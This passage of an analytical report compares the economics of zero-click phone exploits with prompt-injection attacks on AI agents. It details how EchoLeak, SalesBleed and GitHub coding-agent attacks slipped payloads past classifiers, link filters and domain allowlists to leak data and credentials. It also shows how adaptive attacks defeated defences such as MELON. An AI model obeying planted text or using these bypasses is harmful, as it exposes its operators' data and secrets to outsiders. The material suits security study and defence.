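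Allodi and colleagues cite earlier research showing that mass attackers prefer flaws that need no action by the user, because attacks using them stay undetected for longer. NSO's customers paid for the same advantage. But mass attackers mostly choose among flaws that are already public, so this preference doesn't show that they would pay millions for a new one.

The data are limited to one company's customers. The slow turnover could also mean that few people were able to write exploits, although the authors think this is unlikely because the underground market is competitive.

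Two of the model's assumptions may fail for payloads. A payload can be a few lines of ordinary text, and if a new one costs almost nothing to develop, the attacker has no reason to wait. The model also assumes that keeping an old exploit working is cheap, but a payload might need constant repair if developers frequently update their AI models and filters. Maintenance would then become the main expense.

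### Governments and criminals as buyers

Herley's profit rule applies only to attackers who want money. A government that wants to read a particular dissident's messages cannot switch to an easier victim, and it does not need to make a profit.

Each pays a very different amount per victim. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a compilation of published and leaked prices, includes a 2016 price list from NSO. A customer paid a $500,000 installation fee and $650,000 to attack ten iPhones or Android phones, or $115,000 per phone including the fee. Another 100 targets cost $800,000, or $8,000 each. The compilation gives a price of about €9,000 per successful infection for Predator, a rival spyware product. Even $8,000 is more than 40,000 times the top price that Herley reports for a hacked computer. NSO's customers also chose their victims and paid for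 monitoring, but no plausible adjustment for these differences would close the gap.

These prices make a zero-click exploit affordable for spyware vendors. A vendor that pays an extra $1 million to remove the click can recover it with 125 additional targets at $8,000 each, before counting its other costs. A criminal selling hacked computers at 18 cents apiece would have to sell more than five million to recover the same amount.

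Governments would probably value some AI agents in the same way. The compilation reports that i-Soon, a Chinese contractor, charged the country's security agencies between $10,000 and $75,000 to break into an email inbox. An agent with access to a diplomat's or journalist's mail could give an attacker much the same information. The attacker could therefore afford to spend thousands of dollars on a payload for that person's agent, even if few other people have agents that can be hijacked. But the attack works only if the target has an agent, whereas almost every target has a phone.

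### How iPhone exploits reached criminals

Criminals who would never commission an expensive exploit may still get one later. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced an iPhone exploit kit through three very different users in less than a year. The kit, which its developers apparently called Coruna, contained 23 exploits that formed five full chains and covered iOS 13.0 to 17.2.1.

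Google first captured parts of the Coruna exploit kit in February 2025, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using it against selected targets. That summer, a suspected Russian espionage group hid the same code on many hacked Ukrainian websites, including those of shops and local services, and attacked only selected iPhone users in one area. By the end of the year, a criminal group operating from China had put the kit on many fake finance and gambling websites, which attacked every vulnerable iPhone that visited, from any location. The Hacker News' *Coruna iOS Exploit Kit Uses 23 Exploits* (2026) cites the security company iVerify, which called this the first observed mass exploitation of iPhones.

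The criminals had changed what happened after the break-in. Their software searched the phone's notes for phrases such as "backup phrase" and "bank account", and tried to steal from 18 cryptocurrency apps. Some comments in this code looked to Google as if a language model had written them. The exploits were unchanged and had detailed documentation in native English. On one site, the criminals had installed the version meant for testing, which is how Google learned the exploits' internal names. The group reused the expensive exploits and did only the cheap work itself, which fits the behaviour that Allodi and colleagues describe.

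Apple had fixed the flaw behind the newest browser exploit in January 2024, nearly two years before Google found the criminal websites, and Help Net Security's *Coruna* describes most of the flaws as "years-old issues". The criminals depended on people who had not updated their phones, but with millions of possible victims, they needed only a small share to be vulnerable.

All three users of Coruna still needed the victim to visit a web page, although the Ukrainian victims did not have to follow a suspicious link because the attackers had hacked sites that people already used. Coruna is therefore evidence that one-click exploits spread to criminals, but it does not show whether zero-click exploits do. Two of its later-stage exploits used flaws that were also used in Operation Triangulation, a spying campaign that broke into iPhones through iMessage without a click. The stages after the first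 break-in can work with either kind of attack, so a criminal may have much of what made a zero-click chain expensive but still lack an exploit that breaks in without a click.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) describes a newer chain, for iOS 18.4 to 18.7, that spread among several attackers from November 2025. They included customers of PARS Defense, a Turkish surveillance company, and the same suspected Russian group that had used Coruna. Google saw the chain used against people in Saudi Arabia, Turkey, Malaysia and Ukraine. These attacks also relied on web pages, including one that imitated a Snapchat site. The group behind the Saudi attacks used faulty code that loaded the wrong exploit for some iPhones, which suggests it had acquired the chain without fully understanding it.

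Google does not know how Coruna changed hands, but suspects an active market for "second hand" zero-day exploits. Resale would make the original investment easier to justify, since an owner could recover some of the cost once an exploit was no longer useful for spying. Theft is another possibility, as the Williams case shows.

Zero-click exploits may spread less because mass use destroys the secrecy that makes them valuable, and because criminals who don't need to reach a particular person can make money from a web page that catches careless visitors. Payloads for AI agents would be easier to pass on than exploits of either kind, zero-click or one-click. Encryption hid part of BLASTPASS from researchers, but a payload has to reach the model as text it can follow, so anyone who finds a working one in an inbox or a log can copy it. An attacker would have trouble keeping a widely used payload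 exclusive, and so would have less reason to pay much for one.

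## How do injection attacks take over an agent with no user present?

In EchoLeak, the 2025 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Copilot read the attacker's email only when an employee asked it something, so the agent was not quite unattended. But researchers have documented the attack in unusual detail, including the obstacles between a stranger's email and a company's files. Several of those obstacles disappear when an agent works alone.

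### EchoLeak, step by step

Before Copilot answers a question, it searches the employee's mail and files for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. It can search anything the employee is allowed to open. Reddy and Gujral assume an attacker who can email the employee but cannot ask Copilot questions, because only people inside the organisation can use it. The attack took four steps.

The email first had to get past a classifier that Microsoft used to recognise and block instructions aimed at Copilot. Aim Labs phrased the email as an ordinary business request to its recipient, because a blunt order to ignore previous instructions would have triggered the classifier. The classifier let the email through, and Copilot followed the request even though it was addressed to a person.

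The second step was to get the data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, so the payload made it add a web link to its answer, with the stolen data written into the address. Opening such a link sends the whole address, including the data, to the attacker's server. Microsoft filtered outside links out of Copilot's answers, but the filter caught only links with the address directly after the link text. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format text, also lets a writer list the address separately under a label. Aim Labs used this second form, known as a reference-style link.

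With these two steps alone, the data left only if the employee clicked the link, so Reddy and Gujral call this version one-click.

To remove the need for a click, Aim Labs replaced the link with an image. The program that displays Copilot's answers loads images automatically, so it would request the image's address as soon as the answer appeared. But Microsoft had also restricted the program to loading images from a list of approved domains, which did not include the attacker's server.

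The last step got around the list by using a Microsoft domain that was on it. Teams, Microsoft's chat program, has a service that fetches content from web addresses to make previews. The image address pointed to this service and contained the attacker's address. The employee's program contacted Teams, and Teams passed the data to the attacker. The employee would at most have seen a broken image.

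Only the first step gave the attacker any control over Copilot, and the other three got data past Microsoft's filters. Zenity traces the image trick back to June 2023, when the researcher Johann Rehberger used it to get data out of an agent in Microsoft's Bing.

The full version still ran only when a question brought the email into Copilot's prompt. In Reddy and Gujral's example, the employee asks about something sensitive, and Copilot's answer leaks that material. The employee's question therefore determined when the attack ran and probably, in part, what it stole.

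Aim Labs reported the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May. Customers did not have to do anything, and Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had used the attack.

### An agent that any email can start

In 2025, Zenity Labs attacked a customer-service agent that ran without waiting for an employee. The agent was Zenity's replica of a McKinsey agent that Microsoft had shown in a promotional video in October 2024. McKinsey's agent forwards each customer request to the most suitable consultant. Zenity gave its replica a file listing which representative handled each account, a tool for looking up customer records in Salesforce and a tool for sending email.

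An attacker who finds such an agent's inbox doesn't know what files or tools the agent has, so the researchers first emailed it to find out. One email made the agent reply with the names of its files. A second made it list its tools, including an internal search tool that Microsoft had built into Copilot Studio. The researchers could then write payloads that named the right file and explained how to use the record-lookup tool. NSO faced a similar problem in FORCEDENTRY, where it had to build a small computer out of drawing commands to navigate the phone's memory.

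The agent sent the data out through its own email tool. Zenity's payloads needed no disguised link, image or approved domain, so three of EchoLeak's four steps were unnecessary. Zenity Labs estimated that the agent could send about 100 rows of a file at a time.

Microsoft took 62 days to issue a fix. Zenity's tests suggested that the fix was mainly a classifier that recognised the payloads and blocked them before they reached the agent. The original payloads stopped working, but Zenity warned that attackers could get past the classifier by rewording them. According to OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), Capsule Security later found flaws in Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce that let attackers steal data through public forms. Both companies patched them.

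Zenity recommends specifying exactly which addresses can start an agent. That would work for an agent that handles mail from a few known suppliers, but hardly for one that answers a public support address, which exists so that strangers can write to the company.

In other attacks from Zenity's AgentFlayer research, a stranger's text can travel further into a company before an AI agent reads it. Many companies automatically copy support emails into Jira as tickets, which a developer may ask the coding tool Cursor to handle. Zenity Labs used such a ticket to make Cursor collect passwords and similar secrets. Cursor refused at first, but complied when the researcher stopped calling the secrets by their usual names.

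The attack worked only if the developer asked Cursor about the ticket and had switched on auto-run, which lets Cursor act without asking for approval each time. Cursor's team called the problem "a known issue" and advised users to connect only to trusted sources. In July 2025, Salesforce did fix the flaw behind the Einstein attack, according to The Decoder.

### Coding agents that any account can start

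Strangers can also start an agent through GitHub, a site where programmers store code and work on it together. On a public project, anyone with an account can usually open an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code). Either can start a workflow, a series of automatic tasks that runs on a temporary computer called a runner.

Many projects now include AI agents in these workflows. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes agents that sort new issues, review proposed changes and run commands during automatic testing. These agents commonly hold a token, a credential that may let them change the project, and some can also reach other secrets on the runner.

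*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) searched GitHub in September 2026 and found about 30,300 workflow files that mentioned Anthropic's Claude Code Action. Another 2,200 mentioned OpenAI's equivalent and 1,600 mentioned Google's. The counts do not show how many of these projects let a stranger start the agent without a maintainer's approval.

The researcher Aonan Guan demonstrated attacks called "Comment and Control" on three such agents. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with helping. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes how each attack worked.

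Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. Guan put commands in the title of a pull request, and the agent ran them. It then included the results, which contained credentials, in the review it posted as a public comment. Guan attacked Google's Gemini CLI Action with an issue containing a passage that imitated a trusted part of the agent's prompt. The agent posted the API key it used to access the model as a comment on the issue. Both agents were supposed to post comments, so the attacker only had to read the page to get the credentials.

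The third attack, on GitHub's Copilot Agent, required a developer to assign the issue to the agent, so it was not zero-click in the phone sense. But the attack hid its payload from that developer. The source text of issues and pull requests can contain notes that GitHub does not display on the page. Most agents receive the source text, so they can read instructions that a maintainer looking at the same issue does not see.

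Nakibly and Babo found a real attack of this kind in Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The GitHub issue looked like a routine crash report, but hidden text in it told the agent that looks for duplicate reports to encode the workflow's token and copy it to a place where a later step might publish it. The encoding would have defeated GitHub's automatic masking of secrets.

### Instructions that arrive as part of the code

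A pull request can also change the file of standing instructions, such as AGENTS.md, that a coding agent reads before it begins a task. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, the runner downloaded the pull request's version of this file before the agent started, so the agent followed instructions that nobody had yet accepted. They note that the best models increasingly resist instructions in a pull request's description, but they consider the file more dangerous because its contents reach the model with the operator's authority.

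The researchers tried eleven attack scenarios on agents from four providers, running real workflows in temporary GitHub projects. At least one serious attack succeeded against every provider's agent. Most of the configurations were the providers' own, but for Gemini the researchers changed the event that started the workflow so that outside pull requests could reach the project's secrets. The Gemini result therefore applies to projects that have made a similar choice.

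Whether an attack worked often depended on details of the runner. In one attack, the agent could read the token because a standard GitHub step had saved it in a settings file. The runner's restrictions on programs and network access had blocked three simpler attempts to steal it. The researchers also compared their live results with three established simulations of attacks on agents. Of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, one simulation missed ten and the other two missed all 14, because the simulated runners had no such settings file.

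Elad Meged of the security company Novee attacked the vendors' own GitHub projects in their default configurations. Underhill (2026), in *Black Hat 2026*, reports that a single issue was enough to start each attack:

- In Claude Code, it led to running code on the runner and stealing credentials for GitHub and Anthropic. According to Expert Insights' *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, Meged found three flaws in succession, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. SC Media reports that one of the later flaws let data leave as coded requests to a page the attacker controlled on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.
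- In Gemini CLI, Meged got past restrictions on which commands the agent could run. Google gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10 and changed what the tool trusts when no person is present.
- In Codex, a payload could write itself into the file of standing instructions, which later stages of the workflow then read. OpenAI separated the stages in its own project, but other projects with a similar design may still be vulnerable.

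Meged traced all three to the same kind of mistake. One part of the software marked something as safe for a limited purpose, and another part later relied on that mark for a riskier one. A vendor can fix this ordinary design error without solving prompt injection.

### SalesBleed waited for an employee

SalesBleed, the September 2026 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, needed a user to trigger it, though early English-language reports left this unclear. *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* (Antipov, 2026) reports that the payload arrived as a new lead, a record of a possible customer, and stayed in the database until an employee asked Agentforce to process it. *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) describes the same trigger. SalesBleed therefore belongs with EchoLeak and the Einstein attack in how much the victim has to do.

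Once started, the agent could look up other sales records the employee was allowed to see. Zenity's researchers took company names, deal sizes and email addresses, and could have requested other data the agent could access.

The data left much as it had in EchoLeak, inside the address of an image that the employee's browser loaded automatically. Salesforce's Trusted URLs filter was meant to block images and links to unapproved domains, but it mishandled some domain endings and special characters. Agentforce could even show the employee a message saying it had blocked the content after the data had already been sent. A second route used Slack, a workplace chat program that automatically opens links to prepare previews.

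Another flaw let the agent post in Slack conversations without asking the employee or showing who had triggered the message. An outsider could therefore use a company's agent to send phishing messages to its staff.

Zenity reported the problems on 1 June 2026. It confirmed the fix to the URL filter on 19 August, although Poireault dates that fix to 18 August. By 21 September Salesforce had also made the agent ask for confirmation before taking risky actions in Slack. 三村 found no public evidence that criminals had used the attack.

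The Hacker News (2025) reported that Itay Ravia, the head of Aim Labs, had described ForcedLeak, an earlier Agentforce flaw, as a variant of EchoLeak. The flaws are similar because an assistant that answers an employee on a screen often has no direct way to contact an outsider, so the attacker has to use whatever the screen loads automatically.

| Attack | What starts the agent | What the agent can do | How the data leaves |
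|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | An employee's question | Read the employee's mail and files | Image request passed on by Teams |
| Copilot Studio replica | Any incoming email | Look up customers, send email | The agent's own email |
| Claude Code Security Review | A pull request | Run commands near stored secrets | Public comment |
| Gemini CLI Action | An issue | Use an API key, post comments | Public comment |
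| SalesBleed | An employee's request | Look up sales records, post in Slack | Image request or Slack preview |

### The four conditions, applied to agents

The zero-click phone attacks depended on open delivery, unrequested processing, a flawed, complex parser, and useful privileges. Unattended agents can meet all four conditions, though not always in the same way.

An attacker can deliver an injection through any channel where an organisation invites messages from the public, such as a support address, an enquiry form or a GitHub project. Unlike a phone number, which reaches one person, these channels reach a function within an organisation, and the attacker can often find them on its website. Automatic copying between systems can carry the message further, as when a support email becomes a Jira ticket. The WhatsApp attackers of 2025 needed a separate flaw to get a stranger's image to the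 parser, but companies often build the equivalent route to their agents themselves.

The cases in the table differ in whether the software processes content without a user's request. Apple and Google decided which files a phone would parse before its owner saw them, and the owner seldom knew. With an agent, the operator makes that decision, and two companies using the same product may choose differently. An agent that waits for a maintainer's approval before it reads a pull request is not processing it without a request. But Isbarov and colleagues point out that once a maintainer approves the run, the agent is as exposed as it would be without the approval step.

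The third condition differs most between phones and agents. A phone exploit needed a particular programming mistake in the phone's parser, and the malicious file stopped working once Apple fixed it. A language model has no comparable list of valid and invalid inputs, so it interprets any text it receives, including a payload. Every agent that reads outside text therefore meets this condition to some degree, though models differ greatly in how often they follow planted instructions. Some attacks on coding agents also relied on ordinary software flaws, such as Gemini CLI's faulty command restrictions, which made them more like phone exploits.

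Attackers start with different privileges in each case. FORCEDENTRY took over a confined program that could do little, so NSO had to escape from it. The Copilot Studio replica already had access to the customer database when the attacker's email arrived. Coding agents lie between the two, because a runner may restrict which programs and websites the agent can use. Isbarov and colleagues tested 69 ways of attacking agents on runners, and 55 failed in live tests. These failures show that an agent can follow a payload without the attacker gaining anything. They don't measure how safe runners are in general, because the researchers deliberately included attacks that they expected the restrictions to stop.

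### What an attacker no longer has to do

None of these attacks had to corrupt the computer's memory to make the agent follow the attacker's instructions. The payload can be a paragraph of ordinary prose, which protections against memory errors don't block.

The attacker still has to get past filters and the model's refusals. Whether an injection gets past them depends on its wording, so the attacker can reword a failed attempt and try again, whereas an exploit developer has to work out what happened inside a crashed program.

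### Whether the same payload works twice

A memory exploit that matches a phone's model and software version tends to work predictably, but an injection payload's success is usually described as a probability because a language model can respond differently to the same text. Nakibly and Babo took 43 attacks from live GitHub issues and pull requests and replayed them offline against five models acting as the targeted agents. One small, fast model carried out the attack in 19% of cases.

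That figure combines attacks, most of which must have been close to certain to work or close to certain to fail in a given set-up. Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and in every GitHub scenario all five runs had the same outcome. A payload that worked half the time would have had only a 6% chance of producing five identical outcomes. An attacker who sends the same payload five times should therefore not expect about one success.

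Much of the uncertainty may thus come from what the attacker doesn't know about the target, such as its model, its operator's instructions and what its runner allows. Some of the scenarios depended more on files and permissions than on persuading the model, so attacks that rely on wording alone could vary more. But where outcomes are this stable, an attacker gains little by repeating a failed payload and has to change it. The Pixel 9 exploit, by contrast, relied on a lucky guess, so an attacker could resend it until it worked.

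If a payload stays in a database, the attacker gets more attempts without sending it again. The SalesBleed lead remained in Salesforce, so every new request about it was another chance for the attack to work. The employee's wording and the other records the agent fetched could differ each time.

### Text that people can read but often do not see

Anyone who finds an injection payload written for an agent can usually tell from its text what the attacker wanted. In the Gemini CLI issue, the hidden text named the agent, the command it should use and the secret it should take.

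Attackers can make a payload harder to notice by using hidden notes, invisible characters or text in the same colour as the background, according to Nakibly and Babo. In one of Zenity's tests against Cursor, the ticket contained encoded instructions, which the model decoded by itself. Someone glancing at a page would miss payloads hidden in these ways, but someone who inspected the source text and decoded it could find them. Hiding a payload can also give defenders something specific to remove. When Nakibly and Babo deleted the hidden notes before replaying the attacks, none succeeded.

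### Permissions instead of a device

Spyware on a phone can record almost everything its owner does on it, as well as conversations nearby. An attacker who hijacks an agent can do only what the agent is allowed to do. The Copilot Studio replica could search every customer's records, though it had no microphone or private photographs. To get the same records through a phone, an attacker would normally have to compromise the phone of an employee with the same access and then find the records.

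An agent's permission to act can matter more than its permission to read. A coding agent that can change a project could add harmful code to software that other people install, so one successful injection might affect thousands of computers. Isbarov et al. and Meged warn of such attacks. Spyware on a phone has no comparable effect unless its owner controls something that others depend on.

The attacker's control may also be brief, because an agent on a GitHub runner normally stops when its task ends, whereas Pegasus keeps collecting data after the first message. To continue the attack, the attacker has to start the agent again, steal a credential that still works, or leave a payload where a later run will read it, as Meged did with Codex.

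### One fix for every customer, if the vendor runs the agent

When the vendor runs the agent, it can protect all its customers at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak and Copilot Studio and Salesforce did with SalesBleed. Attackers could not keep using the old method against customers who were slow to update, whereas Pegasus's operator apparently did so with the Serbian student's iPhone. WhatsApp had the same advantage as these vendors when it blocked NSO's methods on its own servers.

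Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, and Salesforce took 112 days to complete its changes after SalesBleed, but Apple fixed FORCEDENTRY in six days. Apple had more reason to hurry because it knew that attackers were already using the exploit, whereas the researchers who found the agent flaws kept them private until the vendors had finished.

Coding agents are harder to fix centrally because each project keeps its own workflow file, which may specify an old version of the agent. Anthropic added advice to its documentation after Guan's attacks, but Anthropic, Google and GitHub published no security advisories. The Next Web notes that the flaws had no entries in the public catalogue that automatic scanners check, so a project using an old version might never learn that it was vulnerable. Anthropic did register one of the flaws that Meged reported later. Even when a flaw is registered,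 a maintainer has to update the workflow, much as a phone's owner has to install a patch.

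## How much work does a reliable payload take, and how long does it last?

In late 2025, 464 people spent three weeks trying to hijack AI agents with planted text, competing for $40,000 in prizes. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the contest with several model developers and with government AI institutes in Britain and the United States. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the results.

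In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking a user's mail for anything urgent. The contestant wrote one piece of outside text that the agent would read during the task. This payload had to make the agent take a particular harmful step, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In most scenarios, the agent's final answer also had to give the user no hint of what had happened.

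Contestants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3%) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so one success took on average about 200 attempts against Opus 4.5 and 12 against Gemini 2.5 Pro. If an attempt takes two minutes, 200 attempts take less than seven hours, whereas Project Zero needed about eight person-weeks to build the Dolby exploit alone.

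Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts throughout the contest, and contestants did not run out of working payloads.

But these averages combine scenarios with very different success rates. Opus 4.5 failed in only 13 of the 37 scored scenarios. If contestants had spread their roughly 12,000 attempts against it evenly, and each attempt had the same 0.5% chance of success, it would have failed in about 30. Contestants could choose their scenarios, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an attacker who wants one particular action from a well-defended agent may try hundreds of payloads without success.

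Contestants also had information that a real attacker would lack. They could read the agent's conversation up to that point, and they knew which tool call they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind. An outsider would first have to learn such details, as Zenity did by emailing its Copilot Studio replica.

In one respect the contest was harder than attacking an unattended agent, because the agent's final answer also had to deceive a reader. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful step in about 16% of attempts, but its final answer passed that test in only about half of those. The most robust models took the harmful step in 1% to 3% of attempts. When nobody reads the agent's answer, the rate of harmful steps is a better guide than the lower rate of passing both tests.

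### Many tries at one agent, or one try at many

Suppose a payload succeeds in 1% of tests. An attacker who sends it once to a million similar agents can expect about 10,000 successes, but one who sends it once to a single agent has a 99% chance of failing. The second attacker can try again, and if each try has an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − 0.99^n, which is about 63% after 100 tries and 95% after 300.

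However, an average of 1% could also mean that one agent in 100 always follows the payload and the other 99 never do. An attacker with a million targets gets 10,000 successes either way, but in the second case, resending the payload to a single target doesn't raise the chance of success above 1%.

Real agents probably lie between these extremes, because repeated tries face the same model, the same operator's instructions and the same filters. The GitHub attacks that Isbarov and colleagues ran five times were close to the second extreme, since all five runs gave the same result. Changing the payload between tries helps, but two versions of the same idea may fail for the same reason.

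Developers now publish success rates for repeated attacks in their system cards, the testing reports that accompany new models. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the rate had reached 78.6%, or 57.1% with Anthropic's additional safeguards.

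If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6% after about eight attempts and almost 100% after 50. Some test cases must therefore have been much harder to break than others. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts against the same model failed.

Several later results are lower. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy, summarised the coding tests for Claude Fable 5, which gave an adaptive attacker 200 attempts per scenario. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* covers the models OpenAI tested in August. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports a result OpenAI published in October.

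| Model | Reported in 2026 | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Graphical interface, one attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February | Restricted coding, 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Claude Fable 5 | June | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | August | Indirect injection, automated attacker | 3.77% |
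| GPT-6 Sol | October | Indirect injection | 2.87% |

The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests used different tasks and attackers. Opus 4.8 did worse in coding than the older Opus 4.6, probably because the newer test was harder. Even a low success rate can be enough for a persistent attacker. If the 0.41% for Fable 5 is a share of all attempts, 200 attempts at an average scenario would produce about 0.8 successes.

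In OpenAI's tests, planted text was also harder to resist than a user's own instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks and roughly 75 times that share of indirect ones. TechRepublic cautions that these figures measure success in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since these tests. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark in which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells AI security and has an interest in saying so, but its claim also suggests that most existing test payloads fail against that model.

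### Attackers who study the defence

A low success rate may show only that the attacker in the test did not try very hard. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) examined 12 published defences, some against prompt injection and others against users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. The defences' developers had mostly tested them against fixed lists of old attacks or weak automatic ones. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks, which change in response to the defence, and broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

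Two of the defences rely on the wording of the prompt. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive ones succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against a model that its developers had trained to resist injection, fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time and adaptive ones 96%.

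Classifiers that look for malicious text did little better. The adaptive attack got past three of the four tested more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. One successful payload was a short note about company policy saying that anyone who rescheduled a meeting had to log the change by deleting a certain file. It looked like an ordinary office message, so a classifier strict enough to block it would also block a lot of genuine mail.

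Knowing how a defence worked helped attackers but was not essential. A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request to summarise what it has read. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, MELON treats them as the result of planted text. An automated search for payloads beat MELON 76% of the time when it had no information about this check. When it was given full details of the check, it produced payloads that told the agent to behave normally if it was only summarising, and the rate rose to 95%.

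These figures show that working payloads exist, but not that they are easy to find. The researchers assumed that the attacker had plenty of computing power and deliberately did not measure how much work it would take to break each defence. A 95% success rate after a long search also does not mean that the first email has a 95% chance of working.

### Automated search

Nasr and colleagues attacked most of the injection defences with a search in which a language model proposed variations on a payload. A program tried each one on the defended system, scored the results, and started the next round from the best. They also trained a model to write better attacks by rewarding it when its attempts succeeded.

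Earlier methods needed far more tries. One well-known algorithm uses 500 rounds of 512 queries, or 256,000 in all, to produce a string of 20 tokens. The newer methods work with ordinary sentences, but in 2025 people were still better at finding payloads. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69%, while human contestants together succeeded in all of them. The contest had more than 500 participants, so their combined result is weak evidence of how well one hired expert would do.

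Automated attackers have since become a regular part of testing. For the GPT-5.6 tests, OpenAI used GPT-Red, an attacker model it had trained through self-play, in which a model improves by competing against itself or another model. PromptArmor automatically generates its test attacks from ones its researchers have found in the real world. Criminals do not have GPT-Red, but the search methods are public.

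All these methods need feedback. In the classifier tests, the search even received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails an unattended agent may get a revealing reply or nothing at all, and thousands of strange emails to one support address would attract attention. An attacker who wants to automate the search therefore needs a copy of the target.

### How closely an attacker can copy the target

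A spyware vendor can buy the same phone as its target and test an exploit on it in private. Someone attacking an AI agent can usually use the same model, because developers sell access widely, but the operator's instructions, tools and filters are harder to obtain.

Agents on public GitHub projects are the easiest to copy, because the workflow file that sets up the agent is usually public too. An attacker could run a copy in a temporary project, as Isbarov and colleagues did. A company's support agent is harder to copy. Zenity based its replica of McKinsey's agent on a promotional video. Few companies will have made one, and an attacker who worked from such a video might still guess wrong about the filters.

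Testing on a hosted model also sends the payload to the developer's servers, where the developer might notice it. An attacker can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run privately, but payloads developed there may not work on the real target.

### Payloads that work on more than one model

Dziemian and colleagues tested this by taking 2,679 payloads that had succeeded in the contest and rerunning them against all 13 models and two others. How well a payload transferred depended mainly on which model it had first beaten:

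| Model the payload first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | At least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 or Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | More than 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

An attacker could practise in private on Qwen3 VL 235B, which is an open-weight model, but the last row shows that payloads that succeeded against it never worked on Opus 4.5. The first row suggests that a payload that works on the strongest model is worth keeping, because it works on most others about half the time or more. However, that row covers only 44 payloads, and contestants may have reused ideas across models, which would make transfer look easier than it is.

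A payload often failed when the researchers sent it again to a model it had already worked on. The Claude and GPT models followed at least half of the payloads that had worked on them before, so up to half failed. This seems to conflict with the identical outcomes in the GitHub tests. One likely reason for the failures is that contestants could retry a payload until it worked and then submit it, so the collection includes some lucky successes.

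A few payloads worked across many scenarios and models. In 63 nearly identical payloads, one contestant told the agent it was inside a simulation with an imaginary control panel. Versions of this template succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models, with small changes to the wording. The researchers found the template by comparing successful attacks, so the count doesn't show how often it failed.

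There is less evidence on whether a payload works on agents that different companies have set up differently. The simulation template is encouraging for attackers because the contest's scenarios had different tasks and tools. But when the three most effective strategies were listed for each of three agent types (those that use tools, write code or operate a screen), only one strategy appeared on more than one list. The results for Opus 4.6 also varied from 0% to 17.8% depending on where the model was working. An attacker moving from support agents to coding agents would probably have to rewrite the payload, even if both run on the same model.

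### How long a payload lasts

A vendor can fix a hosted agent for every customer at once, while a phone exploit keeps working on phones whose owners have not updated them. The vendor can also retrain the model or change a filter without announcing it, so the attacker may learn of the change only when the payload stops working.

Old payloads can also be less effective against new models. In the reruns, the researchers included Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. On that model, 16% of the payloads still worked, compared with 45% on its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

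Replacement models arrive quickly. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November, 75 days later. Not every operator changes models at once, so a payload may last longer against an agent that is rarely updated than against the vendor's latest product.

Payloads that developers already know about are the least likely to work. According to NeuralTrust, a security vendor, GPT-5.6 resisted at least 99.9% of known attacks that arrived through connectors, the links between a model and services such as email. On a harder set of attacks through search results and other tools, its three versions resisted only 89.7% to 94.6%. The different tools may explain part of that gap. Nasr and colleagues give clearer evidence that the weakness remains after a particular payload stops working, because they attacked the same defences that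 had stopped the older attacks.

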